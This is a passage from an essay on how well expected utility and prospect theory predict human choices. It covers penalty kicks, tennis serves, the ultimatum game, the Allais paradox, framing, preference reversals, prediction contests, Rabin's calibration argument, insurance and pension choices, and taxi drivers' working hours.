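Suppose the goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weak side with probability $q$. If kicks to one side scored more often, every kicker would shoot there, so the goalkeeper should choose $q$ to make the two sides equally good:

$$58.3q + 95.0(1-q) = 92.9q + 69.9(1-q)$$

This gives $q$ = 0.42. We can find the kicker's probabilities in the same way, by making both dives equally good for the goalkeeper.

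| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeepers diving to the weak side | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| Kickers shooting to the weak side | 38.5% | 40.0% |

The minimax forecast closely matches how often players chose each side, and it is much more accurate than a forecast that each player would choose his sides equally often. Palacios-Huerta also found that players' choices didn't depend on their previous ones. But even a perfect minimax forecast is of little help in predicting a single penalty kick, because the best guess, that the ball will go to the natural side, is wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

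The model doesn't treat kicks down the middle as a separate option, and goalkeepers may handle these badly. Michael Bar-Eli and his colleagues reported in 2007 that goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6 per cent of 286 kicks but saved a third of those, compared with about one in seven when they dived. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal if he stood still. The evidence is thin, however, because the goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only about 18 kicks.

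Tennis players have a similar choice when they serve to the receiver's left or right. In a 2001 study, Mark Walker and John Wooders examined ten major matches and sorted the serves into 40 groups, by player and by the side of the court the player served from. If servers follow the minimax strategy, they should win equally often in both directions. Win rates differed significantly between directions in only one of the 40 groups, and chance alone would produce about two. But the players switched direction too often to be random, as people usually do when they try to produce a random sequence. A receiver who noticed could expect a serve to the right more often after one to the left.

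With so few serves in each set, Walker and Wooders could have missed moderate differences in win rates. In 2023, Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders published a study of nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to the prediction, while women's were somewhat further from it. Higher-ranked players were closer to the prediction than lower-ranked ones. Players still switched direction too often for their serves to be fully random.

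*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, by Axel Anderson and others, is less favourable to minimax. It considers a server's chance of winning the whole service game instead of a single point, and rejects the hypothesis that all the serving strategies a player mixes between do equally well. By its estimates, most of the elite servers studied could win more often by serving differently. Minimax therefore predicts how often tennis players win points when serving in each direction better than it predicts the order of their serves or the quality of their overall plan.

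### Dividing money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, say \$10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. With two players, one decision each and a stake that both understand, the game looks easier to predict than a penalty kick. If both players care only about money, the responder will accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this will offer the smallest one possible.

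People don't play this way. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek and his colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Behaviour also varies widely between societies. When Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half.

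The essay *Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that people settle such games using their notions of fairness, and that this is a problem for the idea of a utility function, which should already include everything a person values. Either the function includes fairness, and the players aren't really playing for the money, or they are using values that the function leaves out.

One commenter replied that we can add fairness to the utility function. He also noted that a selfish proposer has a reason to act almost as if he cared about fairness, so that the other player doesn't reject his offer. A generous offer is therefore poor evidence that the proposer is generous. Suppose the players are splitting \$10, and responders accept a \$2 offer half the time and a \$4 offer 95 per cent of the time. A proposer who cares only about money can expect to keep \$4 if he offers \$2 (0.5 ×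 8) and \$5.70 if he offers \$4 (0.95 × 6).

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed a way to add fairness in 1999. In their model, a responder who gets less than the proposer has the utility

$$U = x - \alpha(y - x)$$

where $x$ is her money, $y$ is his, and $\alpha$ is how much she dislikes being behind. If $\alpha$ is 1, an offer of \$3 is worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 to her, so she rejects it and gets 0. An offer of \$4 is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2, so she accepts it.

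This answers the essay's objection if people care only about how the money is finally divided. But Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher showed in 2003 that people also care about what the proposer could have done instead. In their experiment, some offers gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. When the proposer could have chosen an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected this offer, compared with 9 per cent when his only alternative was to keep all 10. The offer divided the money the same way in both cases, so no utility function over the two players' money can predict the difference.

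We could also include the proposer's intentions in the outcome. The commenter is right that the mathematics allows this. But the forecaster then needs to know what each responder regards as a fair choice in that particular situation, and he can't learn this from the rules of the game. The essay is right that finding this out is much of the work of predicting a responder.

### What the successful tasks share

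In the tasks where the method works well, the forecaster knows the main goal in advance or can infer it from many similar choices. A person pointing at a circle wants points, a taxi driver wants to reach an address, and a penalty taker wants to score. The ultimatum game also has a clear payoff, but the players want other things besides that payoff.

Feedback and practice also seem to help. People pointing at a screen have used their hands all their lives and see at once where each touch landed. Professional players have taken thousands of shots or serves against opponents who exploit bad habits, and higher-ranked tennis players play closer to minimax. Children do less well at pointing. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, those aged 6 to 11 aimed too close to the penalty circle and lost more points than they needed to.

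Most of these tasks have few options, or options that differ in only one important way, such as the distance from the red circle. Taxi drivers have far more options, but the destination rules out most routes.

These features usually occur together, so we can't tell from these studies how much each one matters. Nor do they guarantee that the method will predict well. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people earned points by quickly moving a pen towards a line and back. They planned these movements badly, and showing them how much their own movements varied didn't help.

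Wolpert and Landy describe a similar failure when people have a fixed time to hit two targets one after the other. The goal is clear, people see whether they hit, and they only have to divide the time between two movements. Yet they spend too long on the first target even when the second is worth far more, and training doesn't correct this.

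## Where does expected utility fail in simple choices between gambles?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices between gambles, and many people's answers to the pair don't fit any utility function. Choosing between two gambles on paper takes less skill than dividing time between two targets. The chooser can see every prize and probability, and she has no deadline or opponent. A small, clear task is therefore not enough for prediction from values to work.

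### Allais's two choices

Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. This is what each option pays, in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They then choose D, a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, over C, an 11 per cent chance of 100 million, because the two chances feel much alike and D's prize is far larger.

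To see the contradiction, set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 500 million at 1, and call the utility of 100 million $u$. Someone who prefers A to B must have

$$u > 0.10 + 0.89u, \quad \text{so} \quad u > 0.909$$

Someone who prefers D to C must have

$$0.10 > 0.11u, \quad \text{so} \quad u < 0.909$$

No value of $u$ satisfies both. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, shown in the last column of the table, and so do C and D. The independence axiom therefore implies that this column shouldn't matter, and without it the two choices are identical.

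Savage himself failed this test of the axiom at first, by choosing A and D. He then laid the prizes out on tickets like this, changed his second choice from D to C, and decided that he had corrected a mistake.

Stecher et al. (2020) found experimental support for an aversion to getting nothing, and little evidence that people are specially attracted to certainty. But a very low utility for getting nothing can't explain both answers, because it would push $u$ closer to 1 and the chooser would then choose C. The aversion would have to affect the two choices differently.

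Random mistakes don't explain the pattern either. Under softmax, the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their expected utilities, which is $0.11u - 0.10$ both for A over B and for C over D. If someone takes the safer option 70 per cent of the time in each choice, and her mistakes are independent, she will choose A and D 21 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and B and C just as often. Random mistakes therefore produce as many violations in one direction as in the other.

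### How often people give these answers

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies. A draft of the paper covers 83 experiments and lists the answers in each. Six of those experiments appear below, including one from *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. The prizes and probabilities differed between experiments, so each letter stands for the corresponding option in each one. The top prizes are in 2010 dollars.

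| Participants and top prize | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky's participants, imaginary \$751 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Students, imaginary \$8.8 million | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Dutch public, imaginary \$5.7 million | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch public, real \$28 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Dutch students, real \$28 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
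| Another group of students, real \$23 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would be consistent with expected utility half the time, because two of the four possible pairs of answers fit the theory. In four of these six experiments, people did hardly better. But the Dutch students playing for small real prizes almost always gave consistent answers.

In the draft's analysis, describing the gambles as plain lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raised the share of A-and-D answers by about 14 percentage points. These answers were also more common when the middle prize was close to the top one.

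Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile. I think they are right about the A-and-D pattern, but in the experiment in the last row of the table, most people violated expected utility in the opposite direction. The riskier option in that experiment moved probability almost evenly to the best and worst prizes, while Allais's option B moves ten times as much to the best as to the worst. A forecaster would need such details to predict which violation will occur.

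Allais also devised a test in which the experimenter divides both probabilities by the same number. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 80 per cent of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When both chances were divided by four, to 25 and 20 per cent, only 35 per cent preferred the smaller prize.

Noise can explain part of this drop. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so choices should move closer to an even split. Under softmax, a group that split 80 to 20 on the first choice should split about 59 to 41 on the second. The actual figure was 35 per cent, so noise of this kind doesn't explain the whole drop, but it can look like a violation of expected utility. Researchers are still working out how best to test for violations. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired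 Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares asking people to choose between gambles with asking them what each gamble is worth.

### The same outcomes in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman showed that people's choices can also depend on how the outcomes are described. They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

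This is a worse problem for the idea of stable values than Allais's choices. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C can have a fixed ranking of all four gambles that expected utility can't represent. But the two descriptions of the disease programmes refer to the same deaths and survivals, so no ranking of those outcomes can produce both majorities. To predict the choice, we have to know the wording of the question.

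In 2014, a project led by Richard Klein repeated the disease experiment in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original. Researchers also dispute how people interpret the wording. David Mandel found that year that many read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". For those readers the descriptions weren't equivalent, so a forecaster who failed to predict their choices may have misjudged their beliefs, not their values.

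That explanation is less plausible for a problem about money from *Prospect Theory*, reprinted in the magazine Financial Advisor. One group imagined receiving \$1,000 and then chose between a sure gain of \$500 and an even chance of gaining \$1,000 or nothing. Another imagined receiving \$2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of \$500 and an even chance of losing \$1,000 or nothing. Both groups chose between being \$1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of being \$1,000 or \$2,000 richer. Yet 84 per cent of the first group took the certain amount, while 69 per cent of the second gambled.

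### When choices and prices disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. This is called preference reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair of bets in 1979:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | \$4.00 | \$1.00 | \$3.86 |
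| Long shot | 11 in 36 | \$16.00 | \$1.50 | \$3.85 |

Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for \$3.80 and wouldn't sell the long shot for less than \$5. If these prices measure what the bets are worth to her, the long shot is as good as \$5 and the safe bet is only as good as \$3.80, yet she prefers the safe bet. A trader could swap her long shot for the safe bet, buy the safe bet from her for \$3.80 and sell her the long shot again for \$5. She would then have the same long shot and \$1.20 less.

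In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Grether and Plott suspected that the effect came from careless experiments, so they paid people according to their answers and controlled for a dozen other explanations. When people chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot about 70 per cent of the time. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was much rarer.

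Neither changing the utility function nor dropping the independence axiom can explain preference reversals, because any theory in which a person has one ranking of bets and money, and reports it truthfully, predicts that her choices and prices will agree. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people setting too high a price on the bet with the larger but less likely prize. Only about a tenth came from intransitive preferences. People seem to give more weight to the size of the prize when they price a bet than when they choose between bets.

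Preference reversal is a practical problem for forecasters because they have to measure a person's values before they can use them to predict her choices. A forecaster who asked her to price each bet would predict that she will choose the long shot, while one who had watched her choose between bets would predict the safe one. We can't say which forecaster has found her real values without a theory of how she sets prices and how she makes choices.

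### What prospect theory changes

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain the main violations of expected utility, and revised it in 1992. In prospect theory, unlike in expected utility theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present situation, and don't weight outcomes by their plain probabilities.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) used a \$20 bet on a coin toss to argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the usual theory, a person offered the bet compares her current wealth with an even chance of being \$20 richer or poorer. Kahneman and Tversky thought it unrealistic that people consider their total wealth when the bet is so small. According to Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the value function is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses, so people tend to be cautious about gains,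 take risks to avoid losses, and mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

With the parameters from 1992, which *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) still uses to simulate typical people, a gain of $x$ has the value $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of $x$ has the value $-2.25x^{0.88}$. A probability $p$ has the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

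where $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains this gives:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5% | 18.6% | 42.1% | 91.2% |

In the money problem, the sure \$500 is worth 237 to the first group and the gamble is worth 184 (0.421 × 1,000^0.88), so we predict that they will take the sure gain. For the second group, the sure loss is worth −534 and the gamble −446, so we predict that they will gamble.

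The weights are also consistent with Allais's answers. When a gamble has two positive prizes, we give the better one the weight of its own probability. The other gets the weight of the chance of winning at least that much, minus the better prize's weight. If we again set the value of 500 million at 1 and call the value of 100 million $u$, the value of option B is $0.186 + (0.912 - 0.186)u$. Someone prefers A to B if $u$ is above about 0.68, and D to C if it is below about 0.95, so any value in between gives both answers.

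However, the standard value function gives a $u$ of only 0.24 for Allais's prizes, so prospect theory with its usual parameters predicts B and D. It allows the original paradox only with other parameters. The usual parameters do predict the paradox in Kahneman and Tversky's version, where the prizes are 2,400 and 2,500 pounds. There $u$ is 0.96, which is within the range that produces the paradox, 0.79 to 0.98.

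Describing the theory in words can hide this kind of difficulty. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates prospect theory with Anthony, who has \$1 million, and Betty, who has \$4 million. Each can either end up with \$2 million for certain or take an even chance of ending up with \$1 million or \$4 million. The textbook predicts that Anthony will probably take the certain amount, since he is choosing between gains, and that Betty will gamble to avoid a loss. But under the 1992 parameters, Anthony's gamble is worth about 11 per cent more than his sure gain, so the theory predicts that he will gamble too.

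The weighting function changes a person's machinery rather than her values. A person can know that a chance is 1 per cent and still treat it as 5.5 per cent when she decides. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, describes how Kahneman and Tversky used such weights to explain what people choose when an experimenter divides both probabilities by the same number. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* points out that if we assume expected utility instead, we can confuse what people value with how they weight uncertainty.

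Prospect theory's value function changes what people are assumed to value, from final wealth to gains and losses. I would still count the choice of reference point as machinery rather than values, because people in the money problem used whichever starting amount the question gave them, and rewording the question can move the reference point without changing what they end up with. We can use prospect theory to predict choices from a given reference point, but we often have to guess which one a person will use. In its ordinary form, the theory also assigns each bet a single value, so it doesn't explain preference reversals.

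### How large is the error?

Experimenters design problems like Allais's to expose failures of expected utility, so the results don't show how often it fails in general. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's original problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94 per cent of the results replicated, though most effects were smaller. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of the choices and expected utility for about 44 per cent. But Kahneman and Tversky had picked these problems because they separate the two theories. Prospect theory also permits more patterns of choice, so if people had answered at random, it would have accounted for about 75 per cent of the choices and expected utility for about 50 per cent.

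A fairer test is out-of-sample prediction. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure for this:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

The naive error is the error of a very simple rule, and the lowest achievable error is the error of the best rule that uses the same information. If these errors are 100 and 60, a model with an error of 62 is 95 per cent complete.

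When Fudenberg and colleagues tested prospect theory, it captured 95 per cent of the predictable variation in how much money people thought various lotteries were worth. Its predictions were still typically off by about 8 units of money (a mean squared error of 67.38). People value the same lottery differently, and no model given only the lottery can predict those differences.

The version of expected utility in that study gives an amount $z$ the utility $z^\theta$, where the single number $\theta$ represents attitude to risk. This model has trouble fitting the typical answers in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, where people valued a 5 per cent chance of \$100 at \$14 and a 95 per cent chance at \$78. Fitting the first answer requires a $\theta$ of about 1.5, which means seeking risk, while fitting the second requires about 0.2, which means strongly avoiding it.

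*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raises the concern that prospect theory may be flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers, which would make the 95 per cent figure less informative. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) partly eases this concern by finding that a version with only two parameters is nearly as complete as the full theory and rules out much more.

The gap between the theories is much smaller in ordinary choices between gambles. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and his colleagues collected choices on about 10,000 problems and used neural networks to find the best utility and weighting functions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that the network based on prospect theory predicted new choices only slightly better than the one based on expected utility. Many of these problems probably have one option that looks better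 under either theory, whereas Allais made his options close in value.

*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes a program that searched the same data for formulas and rediscovered both theories. Its version of prospect theory was 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 82.33 per cent for Peterson's neural version, so a short formula with the right form can do as well as a network here. The best formula added a step that compares the advantages of each gamble.

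### Prediction contests and trained models

In 2015 Ido Erev, Eyal Ert, Ori Plonsky and others held a contest to predict choices in new problems, and they published the results in 2017. The organisers first showed that a single set of problems could reproduce 14 known anomalies, including Allais's, and offered a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) as a baseline. Entrants predicted the share of people choosing each option, and the organisers scored the predictions by mean squared error. The winning entry was a variant of BEAST.

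BEAST assumes that people are sensitive to the average payout but also imagine a few outcomes in biased ways, for example by expecting the worst or treating all outcomes as equally likely. It has no utility curve or weighting function. In Allais's problem, B pays 39 million more than A on average, but its worst outcome is much worse. D also pays 39 million more than C on average, and both can pay nothing. Pessimism therefore counts against B but not against D, which would explain why people choose A and D. BEAST departs from expected utility theory only in how the agent decides, since it assumes the agent just wants money.

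Plonsky and colleagues (2025) combined BEAST with a machine-learning method that corrects its errors. The hybrid won a second contest, and on large datasets it predicted choices better than dozens of behavioural models and better than neural networks trained without BEAST. It also did well in experiments unlike those it was trained on. A theory can therefore help even when there is plenty of data, although the theory that helped here describes how people choose rather than what they want.

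The same year, Marcel Binz and his colleagues created Centaur by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur gave a higher probability to the choices that new participants actually made than specialised psychological models did.

Critics doubt that Centaur does this by understanding the tasks. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the instructions in several tasks and found that, in some, Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the psychological models did. It may be relying on patterns in a person's earlier answers, such as a tendency to repeat them. Such patterns are good for prediction as long as the task stays the same. But if Centaur's predictions don't reflect a change in the instructions, it won't predict what people do when given a new goal, which is where prediction from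 values should help most.

### Noise, practice and higher stakes

Expected utility does better if we judge it person by person and allow for mistakes. In 1994 John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people 100 questions about pairs of gambles, and repeated the questions on another day. They fitted expected utility and its main alternatives to each person's answers, including random noise in each model. For 39 per cent of people, expected utility fitted no worse than any alternative. For the rest, at least one alternative fitted better by a statistically significant margin, though often a small one. Hey and Orme suggested that economists should perhaps study the noise instead of inventing more theories. The comparison didn't test how well the theories predicted choices they hadn't been fitted to.

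People gave the same answer to a repeated question only about three times in four. Suppose someone chooses her favourite in each pair with the same probability $p$, independently each time. She will give the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.75 when $p$ is about 0.85. Even a forecaster who knew her favourites would then mispredict about 15 per cent of her choices, so not every failed prediction is evidence against the theory.

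Practice may reduce the violations. In one of the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed, 13 per cent of professional traders gave the A-and-D answers, compared with 43 per cent of students. But the sample had only 54 traders and 30 students, and people who already think in averages may be more likely to become traders. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker found in 2006 that people moved towards expected utility when they saw the result of each choice, but not when they only had more time to think.

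Feedback doesn't always have this effect. Erev and his co-authors found that people who learn from results tend to give rare events too little weight, whereas people who only read about a gamble tend to give them too much. Someone who tries a gamble ten times, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster each time, has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing the disaster.

Higher stakes don't clearly help either. In Blavatskyy and colleagues' draft, using real rather than hypothetical payments lowered the share of A-and-D answers by about 10 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain. But among experiments with real payments, doubling the prizes raised the share by about 3 points. Few of these experiments paid out more than \$100, so we can learn little from them about decisions such as buying a house.

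### Using a model on new people

A model that predicts one group better may do worse on another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared expected utility and prospect theory with two general machine-learning methods at predicting what people think lotteries are worth. The machine-learning methods were slightly better for most groups when trained and tested on the same group of people. They were less reliable at predicting a new group, and sometimes made much larger errors.

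*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) tests how well theories predict choices when their parameters come from earlier research instead of being fitted to the new data. Expected utility keeps 85 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted, and prospect theory keeps 66 per cent. A third theory, in which people dislike disappointing results, keeps only 3 per cent.

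Expected utility loses the smallest share, but it also starts with less. Einsiedler finds that prospect theory with parameters from earlier research is still the best of the three when judged on both how well a theory predicts and how much it rules out. These parameters work less well for losses than for gains, so a forecaster can't assume that parameters from one kind of lottery choice will suit another.

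## Why does a utility function fitted in one part of life fail in another?

The last section's models lost accuracy when forecasters applied them to a different group of lottery players. Predicting people more broadly means moving a model much further, for example from the bets someone accepts to the insurance she buys. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, showed that a utility function based on total wealth can't fit ordinary caution about small sums without predicting absurd caution about large ones. Economists have often expected one such function to cover bets, burst pipes and pensions, because all three affect a person's total wealth.

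### From a small bet to a large one

Many people would refuse an even bet to lose \$100 or gain \$110. Suppose someone would refuse it however rich or poor she was, her utility depends only on her total wealth, and an extra dollar never matters more to her as she gets richer. Rabin proved that she must then refuse an even bet in which she could lose \$1,000, however much she could gain.

Let $r$ be the utility she would lose if she lost \$100 now. The proof first finds an upper bound on the utility she could get from any gain, then a lower bound on the utility she would lose if she lost \$1,000.

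1. She refuses the small bet, so gaining \$110 adds at most $r$.
2. If she were already \$110 richer, she would refuse it again, so the next \$110 adds no more than losing \$100 would then take away. That \$100 is the top part of the first \$110, where dollars matter least, so it is worth at most 10/11 of the first \$110.
3. In the same way, each further \$110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before. However much she gains, the total can't exceed $r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)^2 + \dots) = 11r$.
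4. Losing \$200 costs her at least $2r$, because the second \$100 matters at least as much as the first.
5. If she were \$200 poorer, she would still refuse the bet, so losing another \$100 would cost her at least as much as gaining \$110 would add. Dollars matter at least as much to her there as they do now, so that \$110 is worth at least $1.1r$. The next \$200 she loses therefore costs at least $2.2r$.
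6. Each further \$200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Losing \$1,000 costs at least $2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + 1.1^3 + 1.1^4) = 12.2r$.

Since $12.2r$ is more than $11r$, no prize is large enough. By the same calculation, she would refuse an even bet to lose \$800 or gain \$2,090, which most people would gladly take.

A forecaster who starts from large sums has the opposite problem. Suppose someone has \$100,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. She will risk losing half of it on a coin toss only if she could win more than \$100,000, which seems reasonably cautious. But she will also risk \$100 on a coin toss to win anything over \$100.10, so the forecaster will predict that she takes the bet that many people refuse.

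Giving up the independence axiom doesn't remove the difficulty. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to a wide range of other theories.

### Does she really refuse at every level of wealth?

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano objected in 2006 that Rabin's premise is implausible. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, refuses the small bet only if everything she owns is worth less than \$1,100. Nobody has watched one person face the bet at every level of wealth, so we don't know that anyone would always refuse it.

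The objection is fair, but the argument works with a much weaker assumption. Suppose she would refuse the small bet at any wealth from \$800 below her present level to \$10,000 above it, and we assume nothing about what she would do if she were richer. By the same reasoning, she must still refuse an even bet to lose \$1,000 or gain \$700,000. To avoid that conclusion, we would have to suppose that being a few thousand dollars richer would make her accept the small bet.

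James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj gave a different reply in 2006. The axioms of expected utility don't specify what the outcomes are, so utility could depend on income, meaning the amount she wins or loses, instead of her final wealth. Suppose each dollar gained adds 1 to her utility and each dollar lost subtracts 1.2. She will refuse to risk \$100 for \$110 at any level of wealth, since 110 is less than 120, but she will risk \$1,000 for \$1,250. This avoids Rabin's result, because we can no longer infer how much she values a large gain from her refusals at other levels of wealth.

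But a utility function over income predicts less, because two choices that leave her equally rich can have different values, as in prospect theory. The forecaster also has to know which sums she counts as income and over what period. Rabin suspected that people refuse the small bet because they mind losses more than they enjoy gains.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, tested this reply by combining experimental bets by people in Paraguay with a survey of their incomes. She measured their caution by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. On the assumption that they had to spend their winnings at once, their choices implied an average coefficient of 1.92, an ordinary value. On the assumption that they could save the money and spend it later, the coefficients ran into the thousands. Someone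 with a coefficient of 1,000 would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing a thousandth of her wealth, however much she might win otherwise. Since people can usually save at least some of what they win, Schechter's results suggest that the participants considered the bet separately from the rest of their finances.

### Insurance and pensions

People reveal their attitude to risk when they choose an insurance deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. Suppose a household has a 5 per cent chance of making a claim this year and pays \$20 to cut its deductible from \$500 to \$250. The extra cover saves it \$12.50 on average, so paying \$20 suggests some aversion to risk. Each choice of deductible fits a range of levels of risk aversion. If the household's attitude is stable, the ranges from its different policies should overlap.

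Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, ran this test on households that had insured both a home and a car. They assumed that the households knew their true chances of making a claim and maximised expected utility. They rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable, and many households seemed more risk-averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars. A utility function fitted to those households' car policies would have predicted less home cover than they bought.

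In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) asked the easier question of whether people who take more risk than their colleagues in one area also do so in others, even if everyone is more cautious in some areas than in others. They studied 12,752 American employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company, who chose five kinds of insurance and decided how much of their pension contributions to put into low-risk funds. In 2004 the company introduced new health, drug and dental plans, so employees couldn't keep their old ones.

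A rank correlation measures how closely two choices put the employees in the same order, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Here are some of the pairs:

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
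| Health insurance and pension | 0.06 |
| Dental insurance and pension | 0.04 |

The average correlation over all fifteen pairs was 0.19, but a correlation can be that low even if everyone has a perfectly stable attitude to risk. Suppose ten employees differ only in how cautious they are. Dental cover is so cheap that everyone except the least cautious employee buys it, and disability cover is so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. Their ranking by caution explains all twenty choices, yet the correlation between buying dental cover and buying disability cover is only 0.11.

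Einav and colleagues therefore compared how well an employee's other choices and her personal details predicted each choice. Her other five choices explained between 10 and 37 per cent of the variation in each insurance choice, while her age, sex, pay and other personal details explained between 2.5 and 4.4 per cent. For the pension choice, her other choices explained 0.4 per cent and her personal details explained 4.3 per cent.

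They also fitted a simple expected utility model that allowed the workforce as a whole to be more cautious in some areas than in others. Even so, a single level of risk aversion per person could explain all six choices for only about 30 per cent of employees. The link between insurance and pension choices was somewhat stronger among people who were probably better informed about money. For example, the correlation between health insurance and pension choices, by a similar measure, was 0.07 among salaried staff and 0.01 among hourly workers. Salaried staff may have more consistent preferences, or they may just make fewer mistakes when acting on them.

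The size of the stakes seems to matter too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. Households that were more cautious than others in one choice tended to be more cautious in choices with similar stakes, but not in choices with very different stakes. This is what we would expect from Rabin's argument, and differences in wealth and access to credit didn't appear to explain it.

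### Taxi drivers and the daily target

A similar problem comes up in choices that involve no lottery, such as how long to work. A taxi driver who wants money and free time, and whose hourly earnings vary from day to day, should work longer on good days and go home early on bad ones. In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that many New York drivers did the opposite. In two of their three samples, drivers worked significantly fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers, a 10 per cent rise in hourly earnings went with about 10 per cent fewer hours.

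The four economists suggested that these drivers decide one day at a time and stop when they reach a rough target. A driver with a \$200 target works ten hours on a \$20-an-hour day and eight hours on a \$25-an-hour day, and makes \$400 in eighteen hours. If he worked eight hours on the \$20-an-hour day and ten on the \$25-an-hour day, he would make \$410 in the same time.

Errors in the records can produce the same pattern. If a driver earns \$200 in eight hours but writes down ten, his hourly earnings appear to be \$20 instead of \$25, so a long day looks like a badly paid one. Camerer and his co-authors tried to correct for this using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but their samples were small.

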